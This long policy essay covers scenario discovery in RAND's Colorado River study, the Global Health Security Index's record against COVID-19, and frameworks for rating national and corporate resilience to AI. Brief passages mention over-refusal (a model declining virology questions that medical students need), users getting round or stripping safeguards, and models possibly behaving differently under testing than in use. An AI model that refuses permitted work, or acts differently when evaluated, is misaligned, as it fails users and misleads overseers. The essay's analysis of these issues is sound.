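The futures differed in how much water the river carried, how much water people wanted, and how the dams operated. The team assembled 1,959 sequences of river flow from four sources. Of these, 103 came from the measured record and 112 from climate models. Another 1,244 came from a much longer history that scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, with each sequence starting in a different year. The remaining 500 blended the tree-ring history with the measured record. Combining every sequence with six demand scenarios and two sets of reservoir rules produced 1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures.

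The bureau's model, the Colorado River Simulation System, then calculated how water would move through the rivers and 12 reservoirs each month from 2012 to 2060. The team ran it for the current plan and later for four alternatives. If every strategy was tested against every future, that makes 117,540 runs, which is consistent with the figure of over 100,000 simulations in the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New Generation of Water Planners Confronts Change Along the Colorado River*.

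The share of these futures in which a plan fails should not be read as the probability that it will fail, because nobody assigned probabilities to the futures. Replays of the tree-ring record make up nearly two thirds of the flow sequences, and climate model projections make up less than 6%, mostly because a reconstruction covering more than a thousand years has many possible starting years. Someone who trusted the climate models most would want them to supply a much larger share.

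### Scenario discovery

A water manager needs to know which conditions to look out for, and a list of several thousand futures in which a plan fails doesn't make that clear. *Scenario discovery* is a computer search for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant 2009) describes its purpose as finding the sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. In narrative scenario planning, by contrast, people usually write a few stories about the future before testing plans against them.

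Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert gave the standard account in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). The "box" is a set of limits on a few variables, such as "average flow below this and demand above that". The usual search algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains every future. It compares the effect of cutting a thin slice off each side, perhaps the wettest 5% of futures or the 5% with the lowest demand, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures inside. It then repeats this on the smaller box.

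Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. If the first cut removes the 50 wettest futures, and the plan succeeded in all of them, its failure rate inside the box rises from 20% to 21%. After about 33 cuts, each removing 5% of the remaining futures, roughly 180 are left. Suppose the number is exactly 180 and the plan fails in 150 of them.

Two measures show how good this description is. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the box contains, here 150 of 200, or 75%. *Density* is the share of futures in the box that are failures, here 150 of 180, or 83%. Raising one tends to lower the other, as the other rows of this invented example show.

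| Description | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits at all | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Loose limits | 400 | 190 | 95% | 47.5% |
| The description above | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Tight limits | 90 | 88 | 44% | 98% |

The algorithm can't determine which row is best. A manager who wants a cheap early warning might accept the loose limits and their many false alarms. One who has to justify building a desalination plant would probably want a higher density. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions, because people can remember and act on two conditions but not nine.

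The plan also fails in 50 of the 820 futures outside the 180-future box, or only about 6% of them. Analysts can remove the futures in the first box and search the rest for a second box, but sometimes the remaining failures have no simple pattern. A manager who prepares only for the conditions in the first box is still exposed to these other failures.

The mix of futures affects these figures too. If the team had included twice as many futures outside the box, there would be 100 failures there instead of 50, and coverage would drop from 75% to 60%, although neither the river nor the plan had changed. A search can also find a box in random noise. To check for this, Bryant and Lempert repeated the search on random subsets of the data to see whether the same conditions came up.

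### What the search found

For the Lower Basin, the search produced a description with two conditions. The river's long-term average flow at Lee Ferry is below 15 maf a year, and at some point there is an eight-year drought in which the average is below 13 maf. The team named this vulnerability Low Historical Supply, because the measured record already contained such conditions. (RAND uses "vulnerability" for the conditions in which a plan fails, so the word here covers the stress as well as the weakness.)

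The thousands of simulated futures differed in demand and reservoir rules as well as in the river's flow, but the description of the conditions in which the plan fails mentions neither demand nor the rules. Within the range that the team tested, the river's flow mattered more than how people used and managed the water. The thresholds also show that a repeat of past conditions would be enough to cause failure in the Lower Basin.

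The conditions can also be described in terms of climate rather than flow. All the climate projections were at least 2°F (about 1.1°C) warmer than the past. In those futures, the Lower Basin was vulnerable whenever precipitation was less than 105% of the historical average. An increase in rain and snow of less than 5% would not make up for the heat, which dries the soil and evaporates water before it reaches the river.

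The Upper Basin's vulnerability, called Declining Supply, involved flows so low that they appeared only in projections of the future. In 2012, people could easily have dismissed it as a product of pessimistic models.

The following decade was bad for the river, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, then its lowest level since it was first filled in the 1930s. American Rivers' *Report confronts tough choices for the future of the Colorado River* (2021) describes a later study of what it would take to stabilise the system if the climate got no drier than it had been since 2000. The writer John Fleck, quoted in the article, called this a relatively optimistic scenario. Even in that scenario, the Upper Basin could not increase its use beyond about 4 million acre-feet a year, and the Lower Basin would have to adjust to about 6 million. Each had been promised 7.5 million. The article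 sums this up as adapting to a river of 10 to 12 million acre-feet instead of 17 million.

These events suggest that the 2012 team tested its plan against the right kind of adverse conditions. They don't validate the exact thresholds, because there is only one history of the river to check them against, and the drought had already lasted more than ten years when the study appeared.

### Strategies that respond to the river

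After finding the vulnerabilities, the team tested ways to reduce them. The options included water conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse, and desalination. Representatives of the states and other interested groups combined these options into four portfolios. One emphasised reliable deliveries and another the environment. The third included every option from the first two, and the fourth included only the options they shared.

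The team assumed that the states would build projects as conditions worsened, rather than on a fixed schedule. In each simulated year, an imaginary manager checked the river's flow over the previous five years and the levels of Lake Mead and the other giant reservoir, Lake Powell. If these dropped below set thresholds, the manager started the next project on a list ranked by how much water each project would yield for its cost. The quantities to watch are called *signposts*, and the values that set off an action are *triggers*. The same portfolio could therefore lead to heavy spending in a dry future and very little in a wet one.

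In the futures with declining supply, the all-inclusive portfolio and the one built for reliability led to the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead. They cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less, but its costs fell in a narrower range, from $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. The portfolio of common options limited spending and avoided the most controversial projects, but it also protected the lake less.

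Evan Bloom, who had worked on the RAND team, extended the analysis in a 2015 dissertation. He varied the triggers and compared the results with two fixed strategies. Carrying on as before worked badly in dry futures, and taking every available measure wasted money in wet ones. The strategies with triggers did better across the whole range, but they still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a manager who sees five dry years can't tell whether a sixth will follow.

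Bloom also simulated a planner who learns from observed river flows. In 2012 this planner thinks there is a 50% chance of declining supply, a 25% chance of severely declining supply, and a 25% chance of anything else. Flows stay close to average until 2020 and then fall decade by decade, until the long-term average is about 12 maf. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "anything else" but still isn't sure whether the decline is severe, although it is. Large water projects can take a decade or more to build, so waiting for certainty could be a serious mistake.

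On a path like the one the basin was actually on, Bloom's low-regret strategy would add or save 2.1 maf a year by 2030. If the evidence then pointed to a severe decline, that figure would have to rise above 3.6 maf in the following decade. In June 2022, with both reservoirs falling, the federal government asked the states to cut their use by 2 to 4 maf in the next year. The Lower Basin states eventually agreed to save 3 maf in total by the end of 2026, and the federal government paid for most of it. The basin's managers had carried out some of the study's least controversial options after 2012 but had never adopted anything like Bloom's schedule, so they had to find much of the water in an emergency.

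The analysis also narrows the argument about probabilities, which assessors find hard to avoid when they rank their findings. Bloom calculated how likely a severe decline would have to be before the choice of strategy changed. At a probability of about 30%, the options in the Basin Study would probably no longer be enough, and the basin would need more drastic ones, such as water markets, new pricing or new technology. Two officials who put the probability at 40% and 80% can therefore agree that the existing options are insufficient, despite their large disagreement about the climate, but officials at 20% and 40% would still have to resolve theirs.

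### Planning for the years after 2026

The agreements on how to operate the reservoirs and share shortages expire in 2026, as Utah State University's *A Story of Adaptation* (2025) notes. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) reports that the Bureau of Reclamation first tried methods for deep uncertainty in the 2012 study. It argues that the basin needs these methods because the drought had been longer and more severe than expected, projections of flow and demand varied widely, and the people with a stake in the river wanted different things from it.

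The bureau has since used these methods to prepare the next set of rules. The 2012 team mostly tested ways to find or save water, whereas the bureau is now testing the rules themselves, such as how much water to release from Lake Powell and who takes less when the reservoirs are low. It built a public web tool that let anyone design a set of operating rules and see how it performed in many futures. The bureau's draft environmental review, published in January 2026, compared several sets of rules in this way without choosing a preferred one.

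Better analysis has not settled who should give up water. In November 2025 the seven states missed a federal deadline to agree on the outline of a deal. A simulation can show that cutting use by a certain amount keeps Lake Mead above 1,000 feet in most futures, but a farmer in Arizona and a city in Colorado can both accept that result and still insist that the other make the cut.

### Assumptions that hold up a plan

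The Basin Study needed a large model, years of work and a lot of money. *Assumption-based planning*, a much simpler RAND method, needs little more than a written plan and some people willing to criticise it. RAND developed the method mainly for the US Army's medium- and long-term planning, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, but it works for other organisations too.

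Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* is concerned more with making planners face their uncertainties honestly than with how likely a plan is to succeed. The first of its five steps is to list the plan's assumptions, including those people no longer notice they are making. The second is to find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change a lot without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the plan's lifetime. The remaining steps are to choose signposts that would show an assumption starting to fail, shaping actions that make that failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it in case it happens.

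The Colorado River Compact shows what can happen without such an exercise. Its negotiators relied on a short and unusually wet record, and assumed that the river carried enough for 15 maf of entitlements with some left over. That assumption was load-bearing because the compact promised fixed volumes, and vulnerable because a run of ordinary years could disprove it. The ten-year average flow would have been a suitable signpost. Shaping was hardly possible, since nobody could make the river larger, but the negotiators could have hedged by dividing the water by percentage, so that everyone's share would shrink with the river. The four Upper Basin states largely did this when they divided their own portion in 1948.

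The fatal assumption is easy to find a century later, but beforehand a list of assumptions may run to dozens, and everyone making the list may overlook the most important one. Assumption-based planning also has no measure of how much of the danger the list captures, whereas coverage and density provide one within the limits of a model.

### Technologies without a tested model

The Colorado model is trustworthy because of the system it describes, and RAND had little to do with that. Water that enters a reservoir must stay there, flow out, seep away or evaporate, and engineers can check the calculations against decades of measurements. Many of the rules for releasing water are set by law. No comparable principle determines how fast companies will adopt a new technology, what people will use it for, or how a government will react.

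RAND's researchers were aware of this problem from the start. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes used the approach to ask what policies people should adopt now for the sake of the whole twenty-first century, a question for which no reliable model existed. They used Wonderland, a deliberately simple model of population, economy and environment in a rich North and a poor South. They thought that even a crude model could be useful if analysts used it to generate many different plausible futures instead of a single prediction. Fixed strategies did badly in some of those futures. A strategy that set a goal for cutting pollution, but relaxed it if the cost rose too high, did better.

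Their argument is sound when a plan fails in a model but weaker when it succeeds. If a plan fails in a crude model for a reason that makes sense, the planners should investigate, whatever the model's other faults. If the plan survives every simulated future, the modeller may simply have left out the event that would have ruined it. The Basin Study has the same weakness to a much smaller degree.

Edmundo Molina-Perez's 2016 dissertation at RAND's graduate school is closer to ordinary technology policy. It examined how governments could help clean energy technologies spread from rich to poorer countries. Molina-Perez tested seven policies in 3,600 futures, which combined 12 versions of the climate's response with 300 combinations of seven technological factors. Under some policies, each region set its own carbon taxes and subsidies. Others added international cooperation through the Green Climate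 Fund, which helps developing countries pay for climate measures.

Carbon taxes moved the simulated world towards clean energy, but in many futures the change was too slow to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Uncertainty about technology mattered as much as uncertainty about the climate. When clean technology was hard to transfer to poorer countries, most combinations of the other factors left no policy that met both the climate target and a limit on costs. No policy was best in every future, so Molina-Perez worked out rules for starting with a modest one and moving to more ambitious ones as conditions became clearer.

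It therefore seems possible to apply the method to a technology when economists have a theory of how it spreads and data on similar technologies. But one of the factors that mattered most was how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels throughout an economy. Economists have to infer this from prices and sales, whereas a gauge measures a river's flow directly. The ease of replacement may also change as the technology improves. A government using it as a signpost might learn its value too late to act on it.

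For some technologies there isn't even a theory. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* tried two ways of coping with that. One experiment generated many scenarios from a reasonable but untested model. The other had no model, only a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another, drawn from one analyst's thinking and group brainstorming. Such a list can help planners notice combinations they would otherwise have overlooked, but it can't be used to calculate whether a plan fails. Experts have to judge that case by case, so a density of 83% would mean only that a simple rule reproduces their opinions fairly well.

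Policy on advanced AI is mostly in this position, so assumption-based planning suits it better than a large simulation. For example, a government might plan to prevent serious harm by testing the most capable AI models before their release. The plan would rest on at least three assumptions: only a few companies can build such models, a model behaves in tests as it will in use, and the harm comes after release, not while a company is using the model internally. For the first assumption, a signpost might be the time it takes other developers to match the leading model. Controls on the sale of specialised chips would be a shaping action, and strengthening hospitals and power grids against misuse of AI would be a hedge. The hedge would also help if either of the other assumptions failed.

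The difficult part is agreeing on triggers in advance. Lake Mead's level already determines water cuts in the Lower Basin, under rules that the states and the federal government signed before the lake was low enough to require them. Anyone can look up the level. A trigger based on the gap between the leading AI company and its competitors would depend on tests that experts dispute and on models that companies may not have disclosed.

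## Scoring countries: health security before COVID-19 and preparedness for AI

The managers of the Colorado River could test their plan on a model of the river. Nobody has a comparable model of how a whole country copes with a new disease, let alone with the misuse of advanced AI, so assessors often record what a country has, such as laboratories, stockpiles and emergency plans, and combine this information into a composite index.

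In October 2019, three organisations published an index of how well prepared 195 countries were for epidemics. COVID-19 tested the index within months, and researchers have argued about the result since. Their argument also matters for AI, because a method proposed in 2025 for assessing countries' preparedness for advanced AI takes much of its data from the index.

### How a composite index works

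People who build an index first decide which concepts they care about. Nobody can measure "preparedness" directly, so they divide it into parts, such as detecting an outbreak and treating the sick, and look for indicators of each part. Hospital beds per 1,000 people might indicate the ability to treat the sick, although beds are of little use without nurses.

Hospital beds and infant deaths are measured in different units, so an index's builders rescale each indicator, often to run from 0 to 100. A common method gives 0 to the country with the worst value and 100 to the one with the best, and places the others in proportion. A country's score therefore depends on which other countries are included. A country with 2.5 beds per 1,000 people scores 50 if the countries range from 0 to 5 beds, but 19 if a country with 13 beds is added.

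Finally, the builders weight the components and combine them, and their choice of formula can determine the ranking. Suppose assessors score two countries on three components of risk, where 10 is the worst possible score.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards | 8 | 4.8 |
| Vulnerability | 2 | 4.8 |
| Lack of coping capacity | 5 | 4.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Geometric mean | about 4.3 | 4.8 |

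Country A is worse off by the arithmetic mean, which adds the three scores and divides by three. Country B is worse off by the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root (for A, 8 × 2 × 5 = 80, whose cube root is about 4.3). Weights can also reverse the order. If vulnerability counts double, A's arithmetic mean falls from 5 to 4.25, while B's stays at 4.8.

Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is uniquely correct. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one component always offsets a point lost on another. The geometric mean is closer to the textbook idea of risk as a product, in which a country with hardly any vulnerability faces little risk even from a frequent hazard.

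But the geometric mean has the opposite effect when the scores measure strengths. If 8, 2 and 5 were country A's scores for detecting outbreaks, delivering vaccines and treating the sick, the geometric mean would penalise A for the 2. That seems right if good detection can't make up for poor vaccine delivery.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American security organisation), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the 2019 Global Health Security Index. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed the framework, according to Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. The index had 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk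 environment" (background conditions such as political stability, inequality and infrastructure).

The overall score was a weighted arithmetic mean of the six categories, and risk environment had the smallest weight, about 13%. The average country scored about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. In February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the country was well prepared.

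Data from before the pandemic gave the index some support. PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, describes an analysis in which the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each 10-point increase in the score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rich countries tend to have both high scores and few such deaths.

### The first tests, in 2020

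Abbey and colleagues compared the index with how 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had fared in the pandemic by 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, tied for 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. The rank correlation was −0.41, so countries with better index scores tended to fare worse.

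The study's own ranking is a weak composite index that includes testing and recovery rates. Testing is part of a country's response to an epidemic, not a result of it, and some countries counted people tested while others counted samples. The recovery figures are worse, with New Zealand's rate given as 124% and Norway's as 0.39%, presumably because Norway recorded hardly any recoveries. Norway had the 16th-lowest death rate of the 36 countries but ranked 26th overall.

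Other early studies used simpler measures and still found no sign that the index worked. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, so countries with higher scores had, if anything, more deaths. The World Health Organization's preparedness assessment had a similar correlation of 0.37. By 2022, most published tests of the index against the pandemic had found that it failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

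### Why later studies disagreed

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The virus reached rich countries with busy airports early and had barely spread in some others by May 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the United Kingdom and the larger countries of the European Union over a longer period. Early on, the correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52, so countries with higher scores again had higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores now had lower death rates. Lithuania, Slovakia and Latvia, which were fourth to sixth in the ranking of May 2020, later had some of the highest excess death rates in the OECD.

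A country with few laboratories misses many COVID-19 deaths, so its record looks better than it is. Researchers can get around this by using *excess deaths*, the number of deaths from all causes above what they would expect in normal years.

Age matters as well, because COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and countries with high scores tend to have old populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They took American COVID-19 death rates for each age group and calculated how many people every other country would have lost at those rates. Then they divided the country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by that number:

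comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US death rate × number of people)

Two hypothetical countries each have 10 million people and 22,000 excess deaths. The first has 500,000 people over 65, and the second has 2 million. If the reference death rate is 2% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else, the expected number of deaths is 14,750 in the first country and 44,000 in the second. The ratio of excess deaths to expected deaths is then about 1.5 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. The two countries have the same crude death rate, but the first did about three times as badly after adjusting for age.

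The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 after it. When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income, each additional 5 points on the index was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. They concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows the same change as each correction is added. It compared countries 300 days after each reported its first case, holding income constant. Each 10% increase in index score was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher. After correcting for missing data, the death rate was about 7% lower, and after also correcting for age, it was about 10% lower. The first two results could easily be due to chance, and the third is of borderline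 statistical significance.

This resolution depends heavily on the choice of data. Ledesma and colleagues took their estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. For countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's.

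Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too much on officially reported deaths. They may be right, since one study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. But sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia had almost no usable death records, so IHME had to estimate deaths there from other characteristics of each country. If those characteristics overlap with what the index measures, some of the correlation comes from how IHME made its estimates. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and a fourth had helped lead the index.

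Studies limited to countries with good death records avoid this problem but exclude most poor countries. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that correcting for age hardly changed the ranking of a selected group of countries. This is consistent with the much larger effect in the 183-country study, because age corrections matter most when a comparison includes countries where half the population is under 20.

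Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 59 countries with complete monthly records. For 2020 and 2021, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across all the countries, but the relationship weakened and mostly lost statistical significance when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. The advanced economies had higher scores (57.9 on average, against 47.4) and fewer excess deaths, so combining the two groups produces a correlation even if scores are only weakly related to excess deaths within each group. However, both groups are small, so the separate analyses could have missed a modest real effect.

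Most plausibly, the index could distinguish rich, stable countries from poor, fragile ones, but was little help in comparing rich countries with one another. Unfortunately, a ranking with the United States and the United Kingdom at the top encourages readers to make that comparison.

### What the index missed in the United States

The United States scored 98.2 out of 100 for detection in the 2019 index, the highest score in the world. But in February 2020, the test kits that the national public health agency had sent to state laboratories didn't work properly, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. The country had the laboratories, but its early testing programme had a single point of failure because they depended on one agency and one set of rules. Counting laboratories can't reveal that dependence.

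Ledesma and colleagues write that the index was meant only to list countries' resources and plans, not to predict how they would respond in a crisis. That is fair, but it greatly limits the index's use. A government that wants to know where its defences would fail needs to know whether those resources and plans will work together.

Their results also suggest that some parts of the inventory matter more than others. Risk environment had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio, at −0.59, and one of its components, government effectiveness, reached −0.60. The correlation was much weaker for emergency planning (−0.27), exercises (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03). These figures aren't adjusted for income. Still, risk environment was the only category whose relationship with deaths also held in the other two sources of data, and the 2019 index gave it the least weight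 of any category.

Giving more weight to risk environment would not have corrected the ranking. The United States scored 78.2 in that category in 2019 and New Zealand 77.2, so even the best category did not indicate which of the two would do better. New Zealand closed its border early, which is easier for an island than for most countries, but the index gave countries credit for not restricting trade and travel during an outbreak. The United Kingdom scored highest in the world for rapid response, although its pandemic plans had concentrated on influenza.

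### From limiting AI to adapting to it

Most early proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI dealt with what companies build, whom they give it to, and which requests it refuses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that society should also adapt, by reducing the harm it can expect from AI systems that people already have. They compared this to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

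They gave three reasons why controls on the technology would not be enough. First, training an AI system of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail because users find ways around them or remove them from models they can download. Third, a model that refuses to discuss virology so that it can't help terrorists is also less useful to medical students.

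Their framework divides the path to harm into use, initial harm and wider impact, with ways to intervene at each stage. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make the staff's contact details harder to find (*avoidance*), train them to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files (*defence*), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what was stolen (*remedy*). For elections, the measures range from criminalising interference to holding the vote again, as several countries have done.

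Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. They call the ability to keep doing this "resilience", although disaster researchers would more often call it "adaptive capacity". They admit the cycle can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after people understood the harm, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did.

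The paper explained how to think of adaptations but not how to measure whether a country had enough of them. Little evidence has accumulated since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (SCAF; Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how prepared a country is for AI. Developers test what an AI model can do, but the same model may be more dangerous in a country with old software and few doctors. An earlier workshop version used the headings vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential. The later version uses vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, in much the same senses as disaster researchers do.

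Adaptive capacity here also includes measures that make harm less likely, and "transformative" measures that make lasting changes to a system, such as using AI to find and repair software flaws on a large scale.

Gandhi and colleagues chose indicators for two kinds of attack that AI might make easier.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital capacity; the population's health; crowding and travel; extremist groups; access to weapons materials, equipment and expertise |
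| Coping capacity | Tracking of incidents and response to them; regional coordination; number of security professionals; how widely users install software patches | Emergency plans and services; crisis management; standards for protective gear; disease surveillance; medical stockpiles; specialists; training for first responders and medical staff |
| Adaptive capacity | Future supply of security workers; software that is secure by design; good practice among websites and open-source developers; security standards; protection of critical infrastructure; AI literacy; active cyber defence; AI tools for monitoring threats and fixing flaws | Long-term health planning; screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other materials; sharing of information on threats; defence policy to NATO standards; protection of the health system; citizens' preparedness; AI tools for screening, detection and early warning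 |

Further vulnerability indicators, which apply to both kinds of attack, cover economic development, democracy and peace, and state capacity. The framework's suggested measures of state capacity include tax revenue and the impartiality of the civil service.

The vulnerability score includes extremist groups, which are a hazard, and reliance on digital services, which is partly a matter of exposure. A country's score could therefore get worse without any change in its own defences. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge a different overlap, between vulnerability and coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm a country would suffer if it did not respond at all, which would separate the two more clearly, but they could not see how to measure it.

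Very few of the indicators concern AI, and most would be the same in an assessment of ordinary hackers or a natural epidemic. They are sensible if AI mainly makes familiar attacks more common, but less helpful if it changes which defences work. A hospital with tested backups, for example, will cope better with familiar attacks whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

### The trial on Australia

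Gandhi and colleagues tried filling in the table for Australia, using public data, to see whether it could be done. They did not calculate an overall score, which was wise for a first attempt because they had no evidence for choosing the weights or formula.

Some of the data ranking Australia against other countries point to the opposite conclusion from data on what it actually has.

| Subject | Flattering measure | Less flattering measure |
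|---|---|---|
| Health system | 5th in the world on the health security index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people; OECD average 4.6 |
| Risky biological research | 2nd in the world on the same index | 50 out of 100; no duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Health emergency staff | Full marks for number of epidemiologists | Only 2 of 6 surveyed hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year |
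| Cyber security | Top tier of a United Nations agency's index | 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |

The second row shows that a country can rank high without scoring well. Australia is second in the world with half marks because most other countries do even worse, but its rank would not make it harder for a terrorist to order DNA in Sydney.

The trial pointed to four areas where Australia might improve: stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies; screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological weapons, and training to respond to such attacks; government bodies' cyber security; and the cyber workforce. These suggestions are reasonable, and Gandhi and colleagues present them cautiously. A reader of the Australian government's own reports could have reached most of them without a framework, but might not have considered them together.

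The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Without a definition of "resilient enough" or a comparable assessment of other countries, nobody can say whether 2.5 beds or 1.8 million software developers is adequate. Recent data were also often hard to find. For chemical and biological risks, the trial relied heavily on the 2021 health security index because its detailed scores are public. There was no equally detailed index for cyber security. In the table, the grade for how Australia compares with a NATO standard is a B minus from "Claude", apparently Anthropic's AI model.

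Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. An assessment describes one moment, but resilience changes constantly. They don't know how much each indicator matters or how the indicators affect one another, and they call their selection provisional. They left out loss of control over AI because the definitions needed to assess it were not yet good enough. They also want the people who would live with the consequences to have a say in which risks count. For these reasons, they describe SCAF as a preliminary input to wider assessments.

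### What the COVID-19 evidence implies for SCAF

No event has tested SCAF the way COVID-19 tested the health security index, but SCAF would probably have several of the same problems. If Australia, Canada and the Netherlands all filled in the table, comparing their totals would probably reveal little, since the older index did poorly among countries of similar wealth. Comparing Australia with a very poor country would be more reliable, but few people would need a framework to see the difference.

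The indicators that would best predict harm may also be the least useful for planning. During COVID-19, the best predictors were general indicators, above all government effectiveness, and SCAF has similar indicators in its state capacity group. A minister can order a stockpile this year but can't make the civil service impartial by decree. Emergency plans are easier to produce and check, but they were much less closely related to the number of deaths.

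Scoring preparedness for AI would also involve counts that are hard to interpret. SCAF treats the number of cyberattacks as a sign of vulnerability. In the Australian data, 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees had been attacked, compared with an OECD average of about 19.5%. This could mean that Australian businesses are easier to attack, or that they are better at noticing attacks. If they are better at noticing, countries would score worse for detecting attacks, just as countries that tested for COVID-19 looked worse because they reported more deaths. Epidemiologists got around the problem by counting deaths from all causes and comparing the total with the normal number. There is no equivalent for cyberattacks, because nobody records a normal level of data theft to compare against.

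Human attackers, unlike viruses, study a country's defences and look for the weakest point, so the lowest score on a list of defences may matter more than the average. For example, a government that protects nine agencies well but leaves a tenth open would get a high average score, and attackers could still get in through the tenth.

This also weakens one use that Gandhi and colleagues propose for SCAF. They suggest AI developers could adjust their safeguards to each country, for example by making a model refuse more requests where cyber resilience is low. But someone in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a badly defended one, so the developer would need to know the victims' location, and it usually knows the user's location at best.

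The biggest omission is that none of the indicators measures how many organisations rely on the same supplier. Gandhi and colleagues mention that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Australia more than A$1 billion, and that Facebook's eight-day block on Australian news in 2021 disrupted public health messages. But a country whose banks, hospitals and telephone networks all use one supplier would get the same score for reliance on digital services as a country where they use ten. Financial authorities have started to look for indicators of this kind of concentration among banks that use AI.

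The table still works reasonably well as a checklist, and its most informative entries record whether people do what the rules require. For example, the share of Australian government bodies that met the required cyber security practices, 15%, is more useful to an assessor than the country's place in the top tier of an index. An easy improvement would be to add more figures of this kind, such as how long a hospital took to restore its records in its last drill.

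### From countries to companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (August 2026) adapted SCAF to companies that sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Gandhi and colleagues had used SCAF to ask how well a country could withstand AI, and Simons and colleagues ask how much a company adds to or takes away from that ability. In their version, a company increases society's vulnerability by spreading agents widely and giving them more autonomy. It adds to coping capacity if customers can stop an agent quickly or undo its mistakes, and to adaptive capacity if it tests agents before release or reports incidents publicly.

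Researchers drew up 16 indicators, based mostly on a list of recommended practices from the University of California, Berkeley, and tried them on Microsoft. They searched 21 of the company's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest for safety measures that Microsoft can also sell, such as tools for checking an AI agent's identity, and weaker for commitments that might cost the company money. The documents contained no commitment to emergency shutdowns and little on compensating people harmed by agents. Models in the highest risk category would get "further review and mitigations", but Microsoft did not rule out releasing them.

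The pattern is plausible, but as Simons and colleagues acknowledge, one company can't establish it, and the search measured what Microsoft writes rather than what it does. They also discuss an objection to the approach, that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from those who create a risk to those who live with it. Assessing the companies partly answers this objection.

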